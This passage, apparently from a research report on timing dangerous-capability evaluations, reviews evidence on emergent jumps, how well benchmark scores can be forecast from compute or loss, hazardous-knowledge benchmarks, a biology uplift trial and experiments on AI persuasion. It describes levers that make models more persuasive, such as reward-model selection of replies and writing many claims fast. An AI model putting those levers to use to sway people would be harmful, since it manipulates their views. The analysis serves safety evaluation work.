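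Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo produced jumps in image networks to show that a scoring rule alone can create them. One network's error in reconstructing pictures fell smoothly as the network grew, but the proportion of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the general case. If an underlying score grows as *a* log *s* + *b*, where *s* is the model's scale, and a benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a threshold, the benchmark will jump at the scale where the score crosses the threshold.

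The two sides agree on more than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual gains, and they found that the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved at model sizes where the usual scores were still flat. But they noted that this did not let them predict where the scores would rise. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claimed only that some reported cases of emergence appear to be mirages, not that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

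Neither side measured how steep the jumps are over a fourfold compute interval. The models in these graphs are far apart in compute. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the next, with 175 billion parameters, used 3.1 × 10^23, about 13 times more. An ability that appears between these two models could have grown gradually over almost two assessment intervals. A compute schedule would have required a test between them, and the published graphs don't show what it would have found.

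### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Some later results are harder to attribute to scoring. Du and colleagues (2024) found that models gained certain abilities once their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and that the threshold remained under continuous scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reproduces their conclusions. The finding supports using loss to measure progress, but it also implies that a small fall in loss matters much more near the threshold than elsewhere. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for an ability that no model has yet shown.

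Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied "stubbornly emergent" breakthroughs, their term for those that remain after researchers choose a more suitable metric. Most scaling studies train one model at each size, but they trained hundreds of small Transformers, with models of the same size differing only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the order of its training data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs learned a general method and the rest did not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success.

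The split did not come from all-or-nothing scoring, because the two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes continuously. They also found a split in a real language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and continued its training 80 times on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near zero and others scored 25%, the level of guessing, or better. The loss on the MMLU questions also formed separate groups, while the training loss across all 80 copies formed one smooth cluster.

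These experiments are small, and the Qwen copies that failed had mostly not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is less worrying than missing knowledge. Zhao and colleagues also cite the 8% of sharply rising BIG-Bench datasets left over from the earlier study as evidence of real emergence. But that study showed only that these remaining cases appeared under two other scoring rules, not that they persist under a smooth one.

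If hazardous skills behave like the addition task, assessments scheduled by compute could come too late, however small the gap in effective compute between models. A developer normally trains its largest model once. That model might lack a skill through bad luck in training, and a successor with slightly more compute might have it in full. A developer could use many small runs to forecast the probability that a model learns the skill, but not the outcome of a single large run.

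Researchers do not agree on why such jumps happen. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post, traces them to attention, the part of a Transformer that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. On this view, a model improves suddenly once its attention has found the right tokens, and the timing is partly random. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks within a single training run and describes several continuous measures of a model's language, including word length and vocabulary, that change abruptly at the same time. Those measures concern the structure of text rather than skill at a task, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities.

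The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and in the loss on individual examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) argues that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the sense physicists use, where a system reorganises internally. It notes that most of the 137 abilities Wei catalogued remain untested against that standard. For scheduling assessments, however, the shape of the curve matters more than the internal mechanism, because even a gradual internal change could take an ability from useless to dangerous between two assessments.

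### Why long hazardous tasks are the hard case

A smooth measure helps developers only if they are tracking it before the jump. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025), whose safety plan assumes that capabilities improve roughly continuously, warns that the focus on smooth metrics may be hindsight bias. Researchers see a score jump, then search for another measure that would have risen steadily, and with enough candidates they may well find one. Finding it afterward does not show that anyone would have chosen it beforehand or known which value corresponded to danger.

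The measure that matters for harm is often one that jumps abruptly. Someone who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to produce a pathogen has no pathogen, and an intruder who gets most of the way into a server has not stolen the data. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledged a version of this point when they wrote that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. Counting wrong digits is a fair way to study how arithmetic improves, but a customer who needs the right total needs every digit to be correct.

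Partial ability can still be dangerous when a person supplies the rest. If a skilled user can do 15 of the 20 steps alone, the model has to do only five, and at a reliability of 0.90 per step it completes them 59% of the time, compared with 12% for all 20. The same model can therefore be nearly harmless when a novice uses it and a real help to an expert, so evaluators need to specify which kind of user a test represents.

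For short questions with known answers, a developer can track the log-likelihood of the correct answer while accuracy is still zero. Long tasks usually have no single correct text whose probability a tester could track, because they have many acceptable solutions and each action changes the situation the model faces next. Testers can instead measure the success rate over many runs, as OpenAI did for coding problems, but this doesn't work for tasks that current models never complete, as the Google DeepMind researchers also point out.

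Repeated attempts help when the model has some chance of completing every step. Under the ten-try rule of Anthropic's 2023 autonomy test, a model with a 12% chance on each try would pass a task 72% of the time, so the test would trigger well before the model became reliable.

Allowing ten tries doesn't help if a model can't do one of the steps in a task. Suppose a model completes 19 steps with a reliability of 0.99 each but always fails the twentieth because it lacks one skill. Its success rate is zero. If the next model acquires that skill with the same reliability, its success rate on a single try is 82%. This is the worst combination of the mechanisms above, because a single rare skill barely affects the loss but determines whether the whole task succeeds.

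A tester could detect this situation by scoring each step separately and giving the model a correct starting point whenever it fails, so that one missing skill does not hide the other 19. The result would show that the model was one step away from success, but not how much compute the last step would take. The tester would also have to know the steps in advance, and a more capable model might succeed by a route the tester had not thought of.

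## How well can benchmark scores be forecast from compute or loss?

Premise 2 is easiest to check on benchmarks such as MMLU or HumanEval, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They are harmless and inexpensive to run, and researchers have scores for thousands of models. If a developer could not forecast these scores from compute or loss, it would have little reason to trust a forecast for hazardous tasks, where data are much scarcer.

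### Four ways to forecast a score

The most direct method is to plot a benchmark score against training compute and extend the curve. Because a score cannot rise above 100%, researchers often use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b log C))

C is training compute, and the fitted constants a and b set where the rise happens and how steep it is. Owen (2024) fitted curves like this to public models from different developers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that pooling models this way has a weakness because model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so the same FLOP count can correspond to different levels of ability.

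Researchers can forecast a benchmark score from compute in two steps. They fit loss against compute, then fit the score against loss, and combine the two formulas. The first step is reliable, as OpenAI's and Marin's forecasts showed, and loss should also capture the gains from better recipes that raw compute misses. Premise 2 could fail at the second step.

Both methods are fitted to results from trained models. A team can train a ladder, a series of small models of increasing size that share one recipe, and extend the trend to a model too expensive to train as a test. Bhagia and colleagues (2024) used ladders in a version of the two-step fit whose middle quantity is the loss on the task's answers rather than on general text. An observational fit instead uses the published scores of existing models. This provides many more data points, but the models differ in architecture, training data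 and other respects.

Forecasting accuracy directly from compute works fairly well over short distances when the training recipe is held constant. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy against compute for runs of between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then forecasts runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was below three percentage points for both a simple power law and a more flexible curve that allows a bend. The fits used only runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores varied too much, so the method works only once an ability is already visible in the scores.

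### An accurate average of unpredictable tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, carried out the best-known test of the two-step method. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three large collections of web text called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The average share of benchmark questions that the models got wrong, Err, fell with the loss L in a regular way:

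Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from the fit, and ε is the error rate that a model with a very high loss would approach. Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula to six small runs and used it to forecast the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. Training that model took about 20 times as much compute as the six small runs together. The table shows how far the forecasts missed, as a percentage of the model's true error rate.

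| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA consist of science questions, LAMBADA requires predicting the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a description. If a model got 40% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a forecast of that error rate that was off by 80% in relative terms would be either 72% or 8%. Such a forecast is too inaccurate to show whether the model can do the task.

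Both results can hold for the same data because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If the forecasts for 17 tasks were each off by about 20%, and the errors were independent, the forecast of the average would be off by about 5%. Gadre and colleagues also fitted their formula to the average, so most of the irregularities had already cancelled before the fit. The 0.05% error was still partly luck, since the forecast of the average was off by 3.6% for a different target, a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion RedPajama tokens.

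The forecast also depended heavily on the largest of the six small runs. When Gadre and colleagues left it out, the error for the 17-task average on RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. By the 6ND estimate, that run used about 1/24 of the target's compute, while the next largest used only about 1/280. Without the largest run, they still predicted the target's loss to within 0.7%. Forecasting scores therefore takes larger experiments than forecasting loss.

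The choice of tasks could have made the forecast look more accurate. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one of their models with 154 million parameters beat chance by ten percentage points. This excluded tasks such as MMLU, on which their models were still close to guessing. To test the effect of this rule, they repeated the forecast with other cutoffs. With all 46 tasks, the predicted average was off by less than 3%, and the error grew sharply only when the cutoff was so strict that very few tasks were left.

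The accuracy of the average therefore did not come from the selection of tasks. But this check offers only limited reassurance, because scores on a task are easy to forecast while every model is guessing. Adding such tasks steadies the average without showing that anyone could forecast when scores on them will start to improve. The list of 17 also counts HellaSwag twice, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with ten.

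Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed the same data separately for each of the 46 tasks. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved nearly linearly with a suitably transformed loss. On the other 28, as the loss improved, scores fell, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves by shape, without a numerical cutoff for a close fit, so the count involves some judgement. A different formula might also fit some of the 28, so 28 is not a count of failed forecasts.

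This is consistent with Gadre and colleagues, who said that single tasks were much harder to forecast than the average. That difficulty matters a great deal for scheduling safety tests. Suppose a model's score on one of the 17 tasks jumps from 20% to 80%. If the other scores stay the same, the 17-task average rises by 3.5 points, and an average over all 46 tasks would rise by 1.3. A developer tracking an average could see a smooth trend while one ability, possibly a dangerous one, changed sharply.

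### How the choice of text changes the answer

Lourie and colleagues found that when loss is used to measure progress, the choice of evaluation text can reverse a conclusion. They compared models trained on C4, which is filtered English web text, with models trained on RedPajama, a mix that includes computer code. They measured each model's loss on held-out C4 text and on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

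On HellaSwag, the models trained on C4 and those trained on RedPajama followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on code, the C4 models seemed far better for their loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when the loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models came out ahead when it was measured on code. The models' scores stayed the same in each comparison, and only the text used to measure the loss changed.

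A likely reason is that C4 contains almost no code, so a model trained on it predicts code badly even if it predicts English well. Its loss on code then understates its ability on English tasks. Premise 2 therefore holds more firmly among models trained on the same data than between models trained on different data. Training mixes change from one model to the next, so a developer that infers effective compute from loss can misjudge it. If the test text resembles the old mix more than the new one, the inferred compute will be too low and the next assessment will come late.

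How predictable scores look also depends on the details of the benchmark. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those from another project, which had trained models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters and tested them on ten of the same tasks. For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell irregularly in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in the other project's. The two projects used different model designs and prompts, and Gadre's version offered fewer answer choices. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only Gadre's data showed a trend, because the other project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues excluded another task, SIQA, because the evaluation software had shipped with a wrong answer key.

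Lourie and colleagues cautioned that their data came from only two projects, which may share unnoticed biases. They also described downstream scaling laws as unreliable under current practice, and compared them to early neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how. Better methods of measuring and fitting could remove some of the irregularity. They advised that, until methods improve, researchers should check that a scaling law holds for a given task before relying on it.

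Loss is an even weaker guide when the models come from different developers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text and compared this with the models' ranking on six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The mean rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation is probably weak partly because this loss does not measure gains from post-training.

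### Fits across public models

Ruan and colleagues worked around the differences between model families. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis to find a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80%.

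Within each family, the first combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Because the pattern was the same across families, Ruan and colleagues could convert any model's scores into the amount of compute that a model in Meta's open Llama 2 family would have needed to match them. This measure is very close to effective compute, except that it is calculated from benchmark scores instead of loss.

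To forecast scores on a new task, Ruan and colleagues fitted a sigmoid that predicts the score from the three combinations. They fitted it on the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and tested it on 30 others. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The curves were smooth but steep, and the fits often located the steep part using only models that scored slightly above chance. Forecasts from training FLOP were much less accurate, which supports counting effective compute instead of raw FLOP.

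They also used models that scored more than ten points lower to forecast the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on tests of multi-step tasks. In May 2024 they registered forecasts for models that did not exist yet. Four months later they checked these forecasts against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that those for the emergent tasks had held up.

This is good evidence that ordinary abilities rise together, which is part of premise 2. It is weaker evidence that compute alone determines them, because the method predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on others. After training, a developer could use the method to estimate the result of an expensive test from the results of cheap ones. Before training, the developer would first have to forecast the results of the cheap tests.

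*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high a benchmark score can go for a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses results for about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026, nearly all with some post-training. For each of six benchmarks, it fits a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores, which only 2% of models should beat. At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted score is 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

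Zhang and colleagues fitted the line to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. For four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A two-point shortfall means that 4% of models beat the line, twice the intended 2%. The sigmoid missed the intended share by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a line that ignored compute, so including compute helped modestly.

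Mathematics was an exception, because scores rose sharply even among models of the same size. In a separate fit by model size and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the score of a model with 13 billion parameters on the hardest questions of the MATH benchmark rose from 3% for the earliest releases to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%. A developer tracking only pretraining compute or parameters would have missed almost all of the improvement in mathematics.

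These tests also provide little evidence about extrapolation, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately compared new models with old ones only within the same range of compute. Their results show how well a relationship holds over time, which a developer needs to know, but not whether it holds for a model larger than any before it.

Like Ruan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that three combinations of benchmark scores covered most of the variation in their data, about 95%. Only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. Ruan and colleagues had found that the other two also generally rose with compute, but they looked only within single families of pretrained models. If Zhang's result is right, an ability that depends mostly on the second or third combination would follow compute much less closely than an overall average does.

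### Better forecasts in 2026

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network, trained on the histories of 144 pretraining runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network predicts scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in its first fifth and the probabilities that the model being trained gave to individual tokens of a test text. The furthest forecast therefore covers a fivefold increase in training compute.

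The forecasting method tested by Hu and colleagues had an average error of 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve that maps loss to score. They gave the curve an advantage by supplying the true future loss, so its error comes entirely from converting loss to score. The curve's error was about four times higher on model families it had not been fitted to than on new runs of families it had.

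A forecast can be poor even if its average error is only a few points, when scores do not vary much. On MMLU, guessing the average score of the training runs missed by 3.9 points. The curve from the true loss missed by 3.6 points, so knowing the loss exactly barely helped on this benchmark. The network missed by 2.0 points.

Hu and colleagues also built two other versions of the network, one that received past scores but no loss and one that received both past scores and the average loss. Adding the average loss made the forecast worse on eight of the ten benchmarks in their main comparison. The full version, which used the probabilities of individual tokens, did better than both on nearly all of the benchmarks. They argue that averaging discards useful information, since two models with the same average loss can predict different tokens well. This is the most direct evidence against using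 average loss as a stand-in for ability, although it comes mostly from models with a billion parameters or fewer.

Patel and colleagues still used a simple curve but looked for a better quantity to plot. They gave the model an expert-written solution and measured how well it predicted each token, for instance whether the token was among its five most likely choices. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct steps as it reads them. Patel and colleagues computed 80 such measures and picked those whose trends were easiest to extrapolate.

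The method was tested on one training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Curves fitted to checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the first 80,000 steps were used to forecast its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, forecasts from the new measures missed by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

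Errors on individual benchmarks varied widely around these averages. The curve from loss was off by 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and by 13.1 on the harder ARC-Challenge. The curve from compute was almost exactly right on OpenBookQA but off by 12.9 points on CommonsenseQA. On HellaSwag, every method fitted the early checkpoints closely, but the curve from loss still overshot the final score by 9.4 points, so a close fit did not guarantee an accurate forecast. Even the expert-based measures were off by 6.9 points on OpenBookQA.

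Patel and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested this kind of forecast on only one model, and only on benchmarks that require little reasoning. They did not test it on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions towards a goal. Following one training run is also easier than comparing models of different sizes, because the data and architecture stay the same.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses cases where small models score near zero and leave no trend to extend. The method gives models varying amounts of help with each question. With enough help, even a small model gets some answers right, and its accuracy rises smoothly as the help increases. The forecaster fits one formula to accuracy as a function of compute and help, then sets the help to zero to predict the large model's unaided score. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard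 fit to compute alone.

This is the most relevant of the new methods for dangerous capabilities, where scores usually start near zero. It assumes that help and extra compute affect accuracy similarly, which may not hold when a model lacks a skill that hints can't supply. The 4.3-point error is a median, so half the forecasts were worse.

### The error at fourfold and tenfold

The table lists forecast errors over distances comparable to an assessment interval. The single-benchmark figures are averages across many benchmarks, and "points" means percentage points of accuracy.

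| Study | What it forecast | Distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Rest of a training run, with a neural network | Up to 5× | 2.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues | The same, from the true loss | Up to 5× | 3.6 points |
| *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* | Larger runs, from compute | Up to 6.7× | Under 3 points |
| Patel and colleagues | End of a training run, from expert solutions | About 18× | 2.4 points |
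| Patel and colleagues | The same, from loss or compute | About 18× | 5.5 to 5.9 points |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tasks, from loss | About 20× | 0.05% to 2.94% of the error rate |
| Gadre and colleagues | Four single tasks, from loss | About 20× | 1.92% to 81.96% of the error rate |

Forecasts of an ordinary benchmark score at four times the compute typically miss by roughly two to four points. None of these studies isolates a tenfold increase, but results for smaller and larger increases suggest errors of three to six points for the standard methods, with occasional misses of more than ten.

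These errors can be converted into compute. Suppose scores on a benchmark rise steadily from 25% to 90% as compute grows ten-thousandfold, so that a fourfold increase adds about ten points. An error of three points then corresponds to a factor of 1.5 in compute, six points to a factor of 2.3, and 13 points to a factor of more than six. The typical error is smaller than the score change from a fourfold increase in compute, but the worst errors are larger. On a task where scores rise more steeply, the same error in points would correspond to less compute, but the score would also change more between two assessments.

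These figures come from small models. The 6.9-billion-parameter model in Gadre's test used about a hundredth of Chinchilla's compute. The largest runs in the direct fits used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly an eighth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Ruan and colleagues included much larger models, but they predicted scores from other scores. For the largest commercial models, there is still little public evidence that compute or loss predicts a single benchmark score, and OpenAI's coding forecasts for GPT-4 are among the few examples.

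## Do hazardous knowledge and persuasion rise in step with compute?

Premise 3 is that performance on hazardous tasks changes with general capability, without large jumps. It is easiest to test for hazardous knowledge and persuasion, because researchers can measure knowledge with a question set and persuasion with a survey. Both rise with compute, but a developer can also change either one a great deal while compute stays the same, and a schedule based on compute would miss those changes.

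### Question sets on dangerous subjects

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each has four choices, so random guessing scores about 25%.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely WMDP scores follow general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and combined each model's results into a single capability score using principal component analysis. They then compared the models' ranking on WMDP with their rankings by capability score and by training FLOP, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the models. The table shows the rank correlations.

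| WMDP subject | With capability score | With training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemical security | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ren and colleagues report these figures with a minus sign because they count a model as safer when it gets more of the questions wrong. In the same analysis, GPQA scores had a correlation of 0.77 with compute, so biosecurity knowledge followed compute more closely than knowledge of graduate-level science did. One plausible reason is that WMDP mostly tests recall of uncommon facts, and larger models trained on more text retain more of them.

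This is good evidence that hazardous knowledge and general ability rise together, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how much scores rise from one model to the next. Suppose five models, each with four times the compute of the one before, score 30%, 31%, 32%, 70% and 71%. Their rank correlation with compute is 1, even though the score jumps 38 points within one assessment interval. The models that Ren and colleagues tested also ranged from half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and it is easy to put models in roughly the right order over so wide a range.

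### Where a question set stops measuring

A question set can measure growth only while scores are between the guessing rate and the maximum. A low-scoring model may beat the guessing rate by spotting patterns in the answer choices. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a subset of the WMDP biology questions that is harder to answer this way, and a version in which the model completes a text instead of choosing an answer.

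Scores barely move near the ceiling. If they follow the S-shaped curve that researchers fit to ordinary benchmarks, a fourfold rise in compute that lifts a model from 50% to 60% would lift a model at 95% to only 96.6%. On a test of about 100 questions, the sampling error at that level is about two points, so a tester could not tell whether the model had advanced by a whole assessment interval.

A question set can also stop being useful as a warning long before scores reach the ceiling. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical knowledge of laboratory methods and troubleshooting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the test's 279 questions require images, and human experts scored only 21.1% on the 107 that don't, which leaves plenty of room for higher scores. But by 2025, frontier models had already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge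 and troubleshooting, so the expert score is no longer a level that models have yet to reach. Nobody has established which higher score would indicate danger.

Harder questions leave testers more room to measure improvement, but a new question set has no scores from older models. Testers would have to run those models on it to see a trend against compute. The correlations that Ren and colleagues found for WMDP predate the VCT and may not hold for it.

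### From right answers to laboratory work

Knowledge scores matter for safety only if they indicate how much a model would help someone do harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this link in a randomised trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, chosen partly for their VCT scores, ran without safety classifiers.

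The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). On the cell task alone, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The models' high scores on knowledge tests did not translate into a large advantage for beginners.

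The trial could not rule out a substantial benefit, however. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

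People with models did get further through the work. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of people with models reached the step. Help at each step may hardly change the number of people who finish, as in the 20-step example, so a tester who counted only finished work would have missed most of the benefit.

The chat logs suggest why test scores overstated practical help. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Beginners also lack the knowledge to recognise a bad answer or ask a good follow-up question, whereas experts wrote the benchmark questions in precise technical terms. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models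 more did not succeed more often at growing cells.

For premise 3, the trial shows that a smooth rise in knowledge scores need not mean a smooth rise in practical help. It does not show how help changes with compute, because it compared people with and without models at a single point in time. Measuring that relationship would require a larger trial that gives different groups models trained with different amounts of compute. The models Hong and colleagues tested are also more than a year old.

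### The persuasive return to compute

Persuasion has been studied across a much wider range of compute, in experiments that measure its effect on people. For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,982 US adults on ten policy positions in April and May 2024. Some participants first read a message of 150 to 250 words written by one of 24 language models or by a human researcher, and a control group read nothing. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between readers and the control group, in percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the open models on the same instructions so that differences in post-training would not distort the comparison.

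A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, and each tenfold rise in parameters added about 2.9 points. If a developer splits extra compute evenly between parameters and data, each tenfold rise in compute adds about 1.5 points. The curve that fitted best was flatter for the largest models. Extrapolating it gives a gain of less than one point from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters. Small models were less persuasive mainly because they wrote incoherent or off-topic messages. The largest models no longer had this problem, so further scaling had little left to improve.

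Conversation leaves more room for persuasion to rise with compute. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with models for about nine minutes on average. The 17 base models spanned more than four orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, from 7 × 10^21 to an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The paper calls this "effective compute", but it is a FLOP count with no adjustment for better methods.

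In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a tenfold rise in compute added 1.59 points to models' persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way. It was 0.32 points among models with their developers' own post-training (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85), so compute had no reliable effect in that group.

Persuasion rises by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a fourfold increase adds about one point to an average effect of 9.4. If persuasion depended only on scale, it would be ideal for scheduled assessments, because it would change so little between them. The table compares the effect of scale with other ways of making a model more persuasive, and its last column shows how much extra pretraining compute would bring the same gain.

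| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent rise in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold pretraining compute | 1.0 | 4× |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 | 2× |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence, against a basic prompt | 2.3 | 28× |
| A reward model, on open models | 2.3 | 29× |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o, at about the same scale | 3.5 | 160× |

The reward model is a second model that predicts how persuasive each of at least 12 candidate replies would be, so the system can send the best one. With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used roughly 50 times as much compute.

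The conversions are rough because the slope is uncertain. The 160-fold figure could be as low as 44-fold or as high as 1,900-fold. Even a 44-fold increase would span more than two and a half fourfold intervals, and OpenAI achieved the corresponding gain between two versions of one model about seven months apart.

### Persuasion beyond human experts

Skilled human persuaders are a natural reference point for a threshold of concern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with frontier models in four preregistered experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. They earned an hourly wage, and the best could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's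 effect on political attitudes and how much further the models moved people.

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | Models' lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent two four-hour sessions practising against the model and seeing what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average. In the last experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the model raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

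The models' lead came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the model to roughly human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate.

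A model's persuasive advantage over human experts seems to depend heavily on how much it writes, which prompts and post-training can change without more pretraining compute. This complicates the case for scheduling assessments by compute. A model still has to be good enough to write relevant claims, but the experiments did not include small models, so they cannot show how much compute that takes or at what level of compute models overtook debaters.

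The models' effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, typically ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The immediate effect is therefore a sensitive measure of ability but a poor estimate of lasting influence.

### What separates a hazard from scale

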